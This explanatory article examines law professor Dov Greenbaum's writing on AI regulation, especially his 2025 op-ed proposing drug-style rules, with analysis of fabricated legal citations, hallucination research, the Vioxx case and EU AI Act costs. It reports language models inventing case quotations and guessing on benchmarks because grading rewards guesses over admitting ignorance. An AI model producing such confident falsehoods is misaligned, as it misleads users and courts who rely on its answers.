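# Dov Greenbaum on regulating AI in the European Union, the United States and Israel

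## Who is Dov Greenbaum, and why does he think AI needs binding rules?

Dov Greenbaum is a law professor at Reichman University in Israel who studies the legal and ethical problems of new technologies. He directs the university's Zvi Meitar Institute for Legal Implications of Emerging Technologies and writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers as well as for law journals. In November 2025, he and Mark Gerstein, a professor of biomedical informatics at Yale, argued in the Los Angeles Times that governments should regulate AI much as they regulate medicines. That op-ed appears to be his fullest public statement on regulating AI. His other writing on AI rules consists of a few newspaper columns, most on narrower questions.

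Greenbaum came to law from biology and computing. According to his page at the Harry Radzyner Law School, Reichman's law faculty, he earned a doctorate at Yale in 2004 with research on informatics and big data, and he has practised law in Silicon Valley and Israel. He is also an adjunct professor of molecular biophysics and biochemistry at Yale. In 2017 he co-wrote an article on AI in legal practice. He and Gerstein have published together since at least 2017, and in 2025 the journal *Science* published their book review *Hidden human costs of AI*.

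From 2020 to early 2023 he also wrote regularly for CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. His 2020 columns included pieces on facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and gene editing. Between 2021 and 2023 he also wrote about satellites, the metaverse and, in November 2021, the use of AI in hiring.

### Three kinds of rule

Governments can set rules for AI in several ways, and they often combine them. A horizontal law covers AI across all sectors. Under sectoral regulation, each regulator writes the rules for its own field, so the medical regulator covers AI in medicine and the banking regulator covers AI in banking. Soft law consists of guidance, standards and ethical codes that have no legal force.

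The European Union has a law that regulates AI across sectors, the EU AI Act of 2024, which the law firm White & Case calls the first comprehensive framework of its kind. The United States has no general AI law and relies on sectoral regulators and the states. Israel has no statute that directly regulates AI, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, and its government prefers sectoral regulation and soft law under its 2023 policy of "responsible innovation".

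### The early columns

Greenbaum's first sustained look at AI governance, in *AI Ethics* (Greenbaum, 2021), compared two pieces of soft law: guidelines that China's Ministry of Science and Technology had just released and a white paper that the World Economic Forum published at about the same time. The Chinese guidelines set out six principles, including fairness, privacy, accountability and human control, along with 18 specific requirements. Under the guidelines, developers should build in ways for people to override an AI system, withdraw from it or shut it down. The Forum wrote for companies and recommended staff training, certification and a chief AI ethics officer whom everyone in the organisation could consult.

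Greenbaum thought it unclear whether anyone outside China would trust the Chinese measures, given the US government's long suspicion of Chinese technology firms. He was more critical of corporate ethics teams, and questioned whether they work when ethics conflicts with a company's other goals. He cited Google, which had fired two prominent ethics researchers for reasons he called suspect, and Facebook, which critics accused of ignoring or obscuring the spread of misinformation on its site.

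In the column, Greenbaum found some comfort in research on machines that make moral judgments themselves, citing a University of Washington system called Delphi that was about 92% accurate, compared with about 50% for OpenAI's GPT-3. He recommended a short ethics course that his own institute had developed with Microsoft. His remarks on Google and Facebook could be read as an early form of his later case for binding rules, but he did not call for legislation in the 2021 column.

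He did not draw it when ChatGPT appeared, either. His December 2022 column for CTech, *Can we talk?*, is about copyright. Most countries refuse to treat an AI system as an author, so a text that copyright would protect if a person had written it falls into the public domain when a chatbot produces it. Greenbaum proposed to justify that result by treating ChatGPT's output as a compilation of earlier human work, like a telephone directory. The law protects compilations only where the selection or arrangement is original. The column doesn't mention false output, and in it Greenbaum even quotes ChatGPT's description of its own workings to support his theory.

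A month later, in January 2023, he wrote a column on VALL-E, a Microsoft system that could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. There he did list dangers: fooling voice locks, realistic deepfakes and general havoc. But most of the column concerns the right of publicity, a person's legal control over the commercial use of their name, image and voice. He cited the American rulings in favour of the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits, after advertisers had hired others to imitate their voices. He also suggested, using a distinction from copyright law, that a cloned voice used to comment on its owner might be lawful parody, while one used for an unrelated purpose might infringe. On safety he was content with Microsoft's own restraint, writing that "fortunately" its responsible-AI principles had led it to withhold the code.

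### The Frankenstein argument

By November 2025, he no longer thought that kind of restraint was enough. In the op-ed *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?*, Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025) wrote that "responsible stewardship cannot be voluntary." The op-ed does not explain the change, and because it was co-written, it is unclear how much of the change was Greenbaum's own.

They start from a reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in which Victor Frankenstein's fault was abandoning his creature after he made it. In the op-ed, they therefore focus on who is responsible for an AI system after its release, and they don't argue against building powerful AI.

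Greenbaum and Gerstein call for binding rules on AI, modelled on drug regulation. They contrast AI with older software, such as a pocket calculator, whose behaviour engineers could show in advance and which failed only if somebody had implemented it badly. Modern AI extracts so many entangled patterns from huge collections of data that even its designers cannot reliably predict the output. They can only watch the system in use, sometimes until after it has done damage. Its false output also stays in circulation. Invented precedents enter legal databases, bad medical advice spreads across health sites, and developers scrape the results back into the training data for their next models. Greenbaum and Gerstein argue that companies will not fix this on their own, because those competing for users' engagement will give up accuracy to gain market share.

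The contrast with older software is overstated. Engineers have formally proved only a small part of the software in use to be correct, and large conventional programs often surprise their makers. But a programmer can usually trace a wrong sum to a faulty line of code and correct it, while nobody can point to the line that makes a language model (a system that learns to produce text by predicting the next word) invent a court case.

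### The fabricated citations

For evidence of harm the op-ed turns to the courts, and there it gets the numbers right and the details wrong.

Greenbaum and Gerstein say that 21 of 23 case citations in a California brief were "nonexistent precedents." In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal counted 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief and found that 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases exist but do not contain the quoted words, and only a few seem to be invented. This makes the problem harder to catch than the op-ed suggests, because a search for the case name would usually turn up a real decision, and only someone who read it would notice that the quotation was fabricated. The lawyer had not read the cases. Mixon recounts in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer polished the brief with ChatGPT and then ran it through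 Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the fabrications still reached the court.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated a trial court's order refusing to reopen a divorce. The order, which the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted and the trial judge issued, relied on two cases that do not exist. The appeals court also found that 11 of the 15 citations in the husband's brief on appeal were bogus, though some of those were real cases with no bearing on the point. It could only speculate that AI had produced the bogus citations. The op-ed conflates the two documents when it says that the court vacated a divorce ruling after discovering that AI had fabricated 11 of 15 citations.

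The accurate account supports Greenbaum and Gerstein's argument better than their own version does. They ask how many fabrications have gone undetected, "ready to corrupt the legal record", and in Georgia two had already passed from a lawyer's filing into a judge's ruling. EDRM's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) quotes a June 2026 decision about a later Georgia trial court order, also drafted by a lawyer, that contained at least one invented case. That decision cites a May 2026 ruling in which Georgia's Supreme Court penalised a lawyer for the same thing. Proskauer's note on *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026) reports that a California appeals court upheld $6,000 in sanctions over a filing with non-existent citations and made-up quotations.

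Nobody knows how often such errors escape notice, because the reported cases include only those that somebody caught. The op-ed gives no source for its claim that documented cases have grown from a few a month to a few a day.

These cases also don't by themselves show that AI developers need binding rules. Lawyers already work under such rules, and the courts applied them. The judges in *Noland* held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not personally read and verified, and they blamed the attorney, not OpenAI. Someone who thinks that duty is enough will see no need to impose another on developers. Greenbaum and Gerstein answer that AI systems invite misplaced trust: "A hammer doesn't pretend to be a carpenter", while a chatbot writes with the same confidence whether it is retrieving a fact or making one up. The repeat cases of 2026, which came after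 widely reported sanctions, lend that answer some support.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

The op-ed's main technical claim is that hallucinations, the industry's word for plausible falsehoods, are "inevitable in these systems." Greenbaum and Gerstein attribute this to a study reported in Science. But according to the Science story, whose text sciencehabit posted on the website Slashdot as *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, the finding "doesn't mean hallucinations are inevitable", because a model could say that it does not know.

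The study behind the story is by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a team from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology. They start from the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical distribution of a large body of text. Suppose, they say, that someone used the model to sort statements into valid and false, calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and tested it on an even mix of the two. Then the share of falsehoods that the model generates has a floor:

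generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data, which is usually small after this stage. If a birthday never appears in the data, the model can sort true dates from false ones no better than chance, so the sorting error is about one half and the first term is about 1. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is tiny, and the model will almost always get the date wrong. By a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. These results hold even when the data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect higher rates when the data do contain errors, which fits the concern raised in the op-ed about false output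 being reused as training data.

But the floor applies to a model fresh from that first stage. Later training can teach it to abstain, and a model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the survival of hallucinations on the way developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing always pays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

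| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher when models are ranked by right answers, although it is wrong almost three times as often. The same post calls the claim that hallucinations are inevitable a common misconception.

Measurements from 2026 support OpenAI's position. The testing firm Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer. The SimpleQA figures give rates of about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini under that definition. On the firm's own test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses different questions, the lowest rate in late 2026 is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts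 wrong answers from right ones on a scale from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, in the same month as the op-ed, the best models scored barely above zero. The best model now scores 54, on a version that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

A rate of 4% still leaves some errors, and cheaper models can do far worse. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist. On average, they made up a meaning 33% of the time. Across all questions, the rate ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3, both older open models that anyone can download. The models that most often declined to discuss invented concepts also tended to decline to discuss real ones.

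So the word "inevitable" should go, and the argument for regulation is stronger without it. How often a model produces falsehoods depends heavily on how a company trains and grades it, and a rule can target those practices. If falsehoods were a fixed property of the technology, a rule could do little more than warn people.

### Why not leave it to the companies?

To argue against voluntary compliance, the op-ed quotes a remark from the Science story that fixing hallucinations would "kill the product." Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, was making a commercial point, that users might go elsewhere if ChatGPT admitted too often that it didn't know the answer. That is a conjecture about customers, and the companies' conduct partly contradicts it. OpenAI had already released a model that declined to answer half the questions on a factual test, and Google has since released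 one that seldom makes up an answer when it doesn't know, with no law setting a limit on either. So Greenbaum and Gerstein's claim that companies will "necessarily" sacrifice accuracy is too strong.

There is good support for a weaker claim, that a developer can look worse than its rivals if its model declines to answer when unsure. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their research that appeared in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they did not. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer that adopted the remedy would fall in any ranking by right answers if its rivals' models kept guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling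 the model the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, so that if declining earns 75% of the credit, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. This competitive disadvantage is a better reason for common rules than anything the op-ed takes from their work, although they address their proposal to the people who run the tests and do not ask for legislation.

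## What system of regulation does he propose?

Greenbaum and Gerstein model their common rules on the regulation of medicines. A drug company cannot foresee everything a new compound will do in the body, so the law makes it control how it manufactures the drug, test it on patients before selling it, and keep watching for harm afterwards. For the same reason, they want governments to put similar duties on AI developers. The proposal fills only a few paragraphs of the op-ed and includes no numerical limits, draft legal text or named regulator. Greenbaum appears to have published no version of it on his own.

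### Training, testing and monitoring

The training standards correspond to the rules on drug manufacture, under which a company controls its ingredients, documents its production and tests the quality of the result. An AI developer would have to record where its training data came from and check it for synthetic content (text or images made by an earlier AI system), so that old errors do not pass into new models. The standards would also require tests for bias across demographic groups and prohibit some categories of content, which Greenbaum and Gerstein don't list.

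These standards alone would do little to reduce hallucination, since Kalai and colleagues showed that even error-free training data do not prevent it. Protecting users from false output would depend mostly on testing and monitoring.

Greenbaum and Gerstein propose testing AI systems before release for high-stakes uses such as legal research, medical advice and financial management. Structured tests would document how often a system errs and establish safety thresholds. They note that most drugs fail their trials, and write, "That's the point." The comparison implies that a regulator should keep a failing AI product off the market, though they do not say so outright.

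Once a product is on sale, its maker would have to track harmful incidents and report them, as drug companies do. The regulator could then order warnings, restrict the product's use or withdraw it. For a legal research tool, a harmful incident might be an invented precedent that reached a court.

These duties would often fall on different companies. Wang and Barocas (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that one company can adapt a model without knowing how another built it, and the builder may not know what the adapted version is for. A small firm that sells a legal research tool built on OpenAI's model could test the tool, but only OpenAI could document the training data. The op-ed does not divide the duties between the two companies.

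### Graduated oversight

To keep the cost of this system from ruining small companies, Greenbaum and Gerstein add what they call graduated oversight, "scaling requirements and costs with demonstrated harm." An AI assistant with a low error rate would get extra monitoring, while the company would have to fix one with a higher rate. If the problems persisted, the regulator would take the product off the market until the company fixed them.

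The rule leaves much undecided. In an example with invented figures, three legal research tools fabricate 2, 30 and 120 of every 1,000 citations, and the most accurate tool is also the most popular.

| Tool | Fabricated per 1,000 citations | Citations produced a month | Fabricated citations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| B | 30 | 500,000 | 15,000 |
| C | 120 | 50,000 | 6,000 |

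Tool A would presumably get extra monitoring, while B and C would need fixes. Withdrawal depends on whether a problem persists, not on how bad it is. So the regulator might withdraw B for staying at 30 but leave C on sale because it was falling from 120 to 60. A regulator who wanted to prevent that would need a second limit, above which a tool leaves the market at once.

The regulator would also have to choose the threshold for mandatory fixes. B would need fixing if the threshold were 10 fabrications per 1,000, but not if it were 50. The count also depends on what the regulator defines as a fabrication. A test for non-existent cases alone would have missed most of the fabrications in *Noland*.

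Greenbaum and Gerstein state the rule in terms of "demonstrated harm" but apply it using error rates. In the table, total harm and error rate rank the tools in opposite orders. The error rate is the better basis for ordering a withdrawal. If the regulator withdrew A because of its total harm and all its users moved to C, those users' fabricated citations would rise from 20,000 a month to 1.2 million. Total harm is more useful for deciding which tools to watch most closely, because a small deterioration in A would do more damage than a large one in C.

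### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the regulator wants to be 95% confident that a tool fabricates fewer than one citation in 1,000, an error rate of 0.1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, a tool at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. Tool A, at twice the limit, would pass them all about once in 400 attempts.

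But good tools would often fail too. A tool with half the permitted error rate would get through 3,000 tests without an error only 22% of the time. A fairer approach would be to run about 17,000 tests and allow up to ten errors. This would protect the public equally well, and the better tool would pass roughly three times in four.

These figures are valid only if the test questions resemble the ones real users ask. A tool might cite famous Supreme Court cases perfectly but invent obscure state ones. The developer also must not see the questions in advance, and the tool must be retested after each significant update.

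With a smaller sample, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a tool fabricates one citation in 300. Its true rate could be as high as 1.6%, but a tool exactly at the 0.1% limit would also fabricate at least one in 300 about a quarter of the time. The tool therefore stays off the market if the company must prove it safe, and stays on if the regulator must prove it unsafe. Testing before release puts the burden on the company, but a rule that responds to "demonstrated harm" seems to put it on the regulator.

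### What happened with Vioxx

Greenbaum and Gerstein cite Vioxx, an arthritis drug that the American company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, as their evidence that monitoring works. They write that surveillance "prevented tens of thousands of deaths" when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered that the drug doubled the risk of heart attacks. They put the number of patients at more than 80 million. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), which uses the drug's chemical name, gives the same figure for users worldwide. The doubling is also roughly right, but it refers to heart attacks and strokes together.

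But Merck, not the FDA, made the discovery that took Vioxx off the market. Merck (2004) told pharmacists that it was withdrawing the drug voluntarily because of three-year data from APPROVe, its own randomised trial of whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps from returning. The European Medicines Agency (2004) gave the same reason. APPROVe took place after the drug's approval, so it was surveillance in a loose sense, but it was not routine monitoring, and Merck had designed it to answer a different question.

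The FDA had received warnings for years. According to testimony at a Senate Finance Committee hearing seven weeks after the withdrawal (*FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005), a Merck study from before the approval had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attack risk. In June 2000 Merck gave the agency the results of a larger trial, VIGOR, in which patients on Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those on another painkiller. The label did not change until April 2002. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, testified that the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He said that managers pressed him to change the conclusions of his own study of the risk, on which he had spent nearly three years, and one of them called it a "scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal.

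Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40% of the victims had probably died, which comes to between 26,000 and 56,000 deaths. He estimated the number of cases by applying the risks seen in Merck's trials to the drug's users. A more cautious calculation from his own study gave about 28,000 cases, not all of them fatal. On his main estimate, "tens of thousands" is the number of people who died while the FDA was monitoring the drug, and he called the affair "a profound regulatory failure." The withdrawal must have saved other people, but the op-ed gives no source for how many.

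The Vioxx case reflects poorly on drug monitoring as it worked at the time, but it is a useful guide to how a regulator should monitor AI.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues asked how soon ordinary medical records could have revealed the danger of Vioxx. They took about 3,200 British patients who had suffered a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure after starting the drug, and compared each patient's use of it in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods. Two years of data were enough to show the link, more than three years before the drug was withdrawn. Growing use of a drug inflates this method's estimates, but a more conventional comparison between patients also found the link after three years. The usual system, in which doctors and patients report suspected side effects, misses more than 90% of serious reactions. It is especially bad at detecting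 harms that are already common, because doctors and patients don't think to blame a drug for a heart attack in a 74-year-old.

A reporting system would miss fabricated citations in much the same way. Lawyers can't report the ones they don't notice, and they may just delete the ones they do. An AI regulator would do better to check samples of a product's output, since checking citations is far easier than tracing a heart attack to a pill.

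*Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts how documents from lawsuits against Merck revealed that it had manipulated data to play down safety results. The published report of one trial left out some of the deaths, and its first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. Graham complained that the FDA office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and was reluctant to admit a mistake. To avoid both problems, Greenbaum and Gerstein's system should have somebody other than the developer test the product, and somebody other than the official who approved it decide whether to withdraw it.

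Their proposal also doesn't weigh harm against benefit, which drug regulators do routinely. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist who testified at the same hearing, calculated from VIGOR that giving Vioxx to 1,000 such patients for a year would prevent about 24 stomach and bowel problems, eight of them serious, and cause six more heart attacks. Under graduated oversight, a tool that fabricates 3% of its citations gets no credit for finding precedents that lawyers would otherwise miss.

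### Is AI enough like a drug?

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose AI model has no fixed formula or approved use. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), a model can behave differently after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), with different users, and when it connects to other systems. Wang and Barocas add that the uses of such a model, from children's stories to computer code, have very little in common. A rule that covers the model itself can therefore refer only to technical properties such as its size, which are a poor guide to the harm it might do. A model's score on general tests likewise often predicts little about its performance in a particular job.

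This is a good argument against approving whole models, but a weaker one against approving particular uses. Wang and Barocas recommend that regulators target uses and their effects, and Greenbaum and Gerstein ask for testing before release only where the stakes are high. A legal research tool has a defined job, and a tester can check a court database to see whether a case it cites exists. Just Security makes a similar point about cybersecurity, where a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. Frequent updates are also less of a problem than they would be for a drug, since a developer can rerun an automated test on every new version.

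But the reply does not deal with the op-ed's own leading example, *Noland*, in which the lawyer used general chatbots rather than a product sold for legal research. Rules limited to legal products would not have covered those chatbots, and rules for every chatbot that can answer a legal question would bring back the problem of unlimited uses. Medicine has a similar difficulty, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. Perhaps the best answer is to rely on monitoring, with a regulator sampling a chatbot's answers to legal questions without having to approve the chatbot for everything else.

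Another worry is that approval protects large companies from competition. Greenbaum and Gerstein raise it themselves: billion-dollar regulatory costs keep small firms out of the drug business and leave treatments for rare diseases undeveloped. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn that some proposed AI rules, including licensing, could favour the companies that already dominate the field. Graduated oversight only partly solves this problem, because a company would have to keep records and run tests before its product had harmed anyone, and a firm with one product may not survive a withdrawal that a large rival could.

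A better reply is that AI tests can be cheap. Clinical trials are expensive largely because companies have to recruit patients and follow them for a long time. Even so, when the FDA approved Vioxx, fewer than 800 people had taken it at the two lower doses for a year or more. A small firm could check several thousand citations against a database in a day, particularly if the regulator supplied the questions. Medical advice would cost more to test, because doctors would have to judge many of the answers.

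It is less clear who would do the regulating. Guha and colleagues found no American agency with the position or resources to audit AI, and they doubt it would be easy to keep outside auditors independent. They advise against creating a new super-agency. Their recommendations include a system for reporting harmful incidents, which overlaps with the monitoring that Greenbaum and Gerstein want. That suggests starting with monitoring and adding tests before release as the regulator gains experience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) describes an alternative, a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise, but Vioxx is a reason to worry about a regulator that depends on the firms it oversees.

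Expertise would not remove the danger of political abuse. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that officials with the power to approve AI models would use it to punish companies out of favour. But Londoño concedes that a process set by Congress, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would be better than the informal vetting that AI companies faced in 2026. The op-ed does not mention appeals, but its reliance on error rates would help somewhat, because a published limit gives an official less room for favouritism than a general judgement that a model is "safe".

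### Other proposals to regulate AI like drugs

Several people called for drug-style approval of AI in 2026, mostly because they feared what the most powerful models could do. Posner, who directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University, wrote *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs* in response to Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic that can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids. Posner objected that no federal agency had the authority to set limits on the release of such a model. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, also raised the idea of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. But the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

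*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton also wanted an FDA-style approval system. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), gives his reasoning. Drug companies have to convince the FDA before they can sell a new medicine, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and Hinton thought AI companies should face at least that requirement. He worried that people were already using AI to improve AI, and guessed that the situation might get much worse within a year or two. Hinton sees the billion dollars as a sign of how seriously society takes drug safety, whereas Greenbaum and Gerstein see it as a cost to avoid.

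Hinton's proposal is closer to actual drug law, because it relies entirely on the decision made before release. Graduated oversight is better suited to frequent errors of moderate seriousness, such as false citations, because a regulator can learn from the mistakes that courts catch and order repairs. It would work badly for a model that could help someone shut down a power grid, because the regulator would act only after the harm it was meant to prevent. Longer tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure, and the result would hold only for ordinary users, not for an attacker searching for a prompt that works.

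## What does he think of the EU AI Act, and is his criticism right?

Greenbaum and Gerstein's op-ed devotes five sentences to the EU AI Act, which they say shows how hard it is to regulate AI without crushing innovation. Companies that build high-risk systems must document how the systems work, assess the risks and monitor them closely. As a result, they argue, "a small startup might spend more on lawyers and paperwork" than on building its product. They say big companies have legal teams that can handle these requirements, but small teams can't manage them.

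These appear to be Greenbaum's only published remarks in English on the Act, and he wrote them with a co-author. They include no cost figures and no call to repeal or amend the law. Saying "might" was prudent because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect in November 2025.

The criticism holds for a young firm with a single inexpensive product and no quality-control procedures of its own. It is much weaker for other firms, and the high-risk duties would not apply to many of the startups Greenbaum and Gerstein have in mind.

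### Which systems are high-risk?

The Act bans a few uses of AI outright, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because the Act lists its purpose as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan as examples of such purposes. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task.

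Greenbaum and Gerstein's examples of high-stakes AI are legal research, medical advice and financial management, but the Act treats most of these as ordinary software. The Act's list of high-risk purposes, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers a tool that helps a judge research the law but not the same tool in a lawyer's office. It covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not a program that manages someone's investments. Medical software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. A general chatbot that answers a question about chest pain does not count as one.

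So a startup selling a research tool to lawyers would have none of the duties the op-ed describes. The chatbots in *Noland* would fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which since August 2025 have required the developer of a new model to publish a summary of its training data. The op-ed's remark that AI companies "need to disclose little" was already out of date in Europe.

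### What must a company do?

A company with a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the company to identify dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. The company must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. For a CV-sorting tool, one threshold might be the largest acceptable gap between the rates at which it wrongly rejects men and women.

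The rules on training data, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, require the company to track how it collected the data and where they came from, and to look for biases and correct them. Its technical documentation must be detailed enough for a regulator to judge whether the system complies.

Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that a person can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. That person must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Greenbaum and Gerstein share that worry, but they don't mention this part of the Act.

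After the sale, the company must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures that assign responsibility for all these jobs.

### How much does it cost?

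Published cost estimates range from about €24,000 to €300,000 or more. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk types. A Korean news report by 송 (2026), *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives a cost of €29,300 per system a year. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*, written before the Act passed, reported a much higher cost of about €300,000 for a small business launching one AI product, also attributing the figure to Commission data.

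Most of the gap comes from the quality management system. The €29,300 figure matches a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, led for the Commission. The researchers took a typical system that cost €170,000 to develop, estimated how many hours each duty would take, and multiplied the hours by wages, which gave €29,277 a year. Almost two thirds of that was for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and only about €8,000 was for documentation and information for users. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and then about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

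The table shows the first-year compliance cost as a share of the cost of building the product, excluding maintenance and assuming that the €29,300 stays the same for larger products.

| Cost of building the product | Duties for the system alone | Duties plus a new quality management system |
|---|---|---|
| €170,000 | 17% | 131–211% |
| €500,000 | 6% | 44–72% |
| €2,000,000 | 1.5% | 11–18% |

On these figures, the startup described in the op-ed does exist. It has no quality management system, and its product cost less to build than a threshold between €220,000 and €360,000. A large company that already has such a system would pay only the smaller amount, so Greenbaum and Gerstein are also right that the burden falls unevenly.

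The figures are rough, since the researchers worked from early plans for the law, before anyone had complied with it. Startups expected similar costs. In a survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarises, about half expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000, and 19% expected to pay more. The German AI association KI-Verband reported that 33% to 50% of the startups' systems would be high-risk, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. But these were companies' guesses, and half of the companies thought the bill would slow innovation. The exemption for systems without significant risk could also lower the high-risk share.

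Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the industry association DigitalEurope, went further than the op-ed, telling DW that a European company now spends more on compliance than on research and development. She was talking about compliance in general, and the interview gives no data for the claim. Andrea Bertolini, an expert interviewed by The Recursive, answered this kind of complaint by saying that compliance is a development cost like any other. That is fair for accuracy testing, which a careful company would do anyway, but it doesn't help a firm with five employees pay for a quality management system.

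A commentary in Fortune (2025) called the case against AI safeguards a "red herring" and blamed other red tape for holding startups back. But it was defending the rules for general-purpose models, which mostly affect very large companies, so it doesn't refute the op-ed's point about small firms.

### What has the EU done for small firms?

The op-ed leaves out the concessions that the Act already contained in 2024. Small firms could submit simplified documentation, faced lower caps on fines, and had priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for developing and testing a product before its sale.

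Four days after the op-ed appeared, the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the Act. This led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to start six days later. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

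The legislators admit in the preamble that the compliance burden had become "heavier than expected". They blame delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which left companies without clear instructions on how to comply. Their admission supports Greenbaum and Gerstein's complaint about cost, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves are excessive.

The most useful change for a startup is that all small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified version of some parts of the quality management system, provided that they have no partner or linked companies. Previously, only microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten employees) could do so. A startup would usually lose this relief if a large corporation owned a quarter of its shares, though the rules are more lenient towards venture capital funds. The Commission has to write guidelines on what firms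 may simplify, and the savings will depend on those guidelines.

The Omnibus also lets "small mid-caps" use the simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept, and gives them the lower caps on fines. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026) defines these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a smaller company the limit is whichever is lower, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

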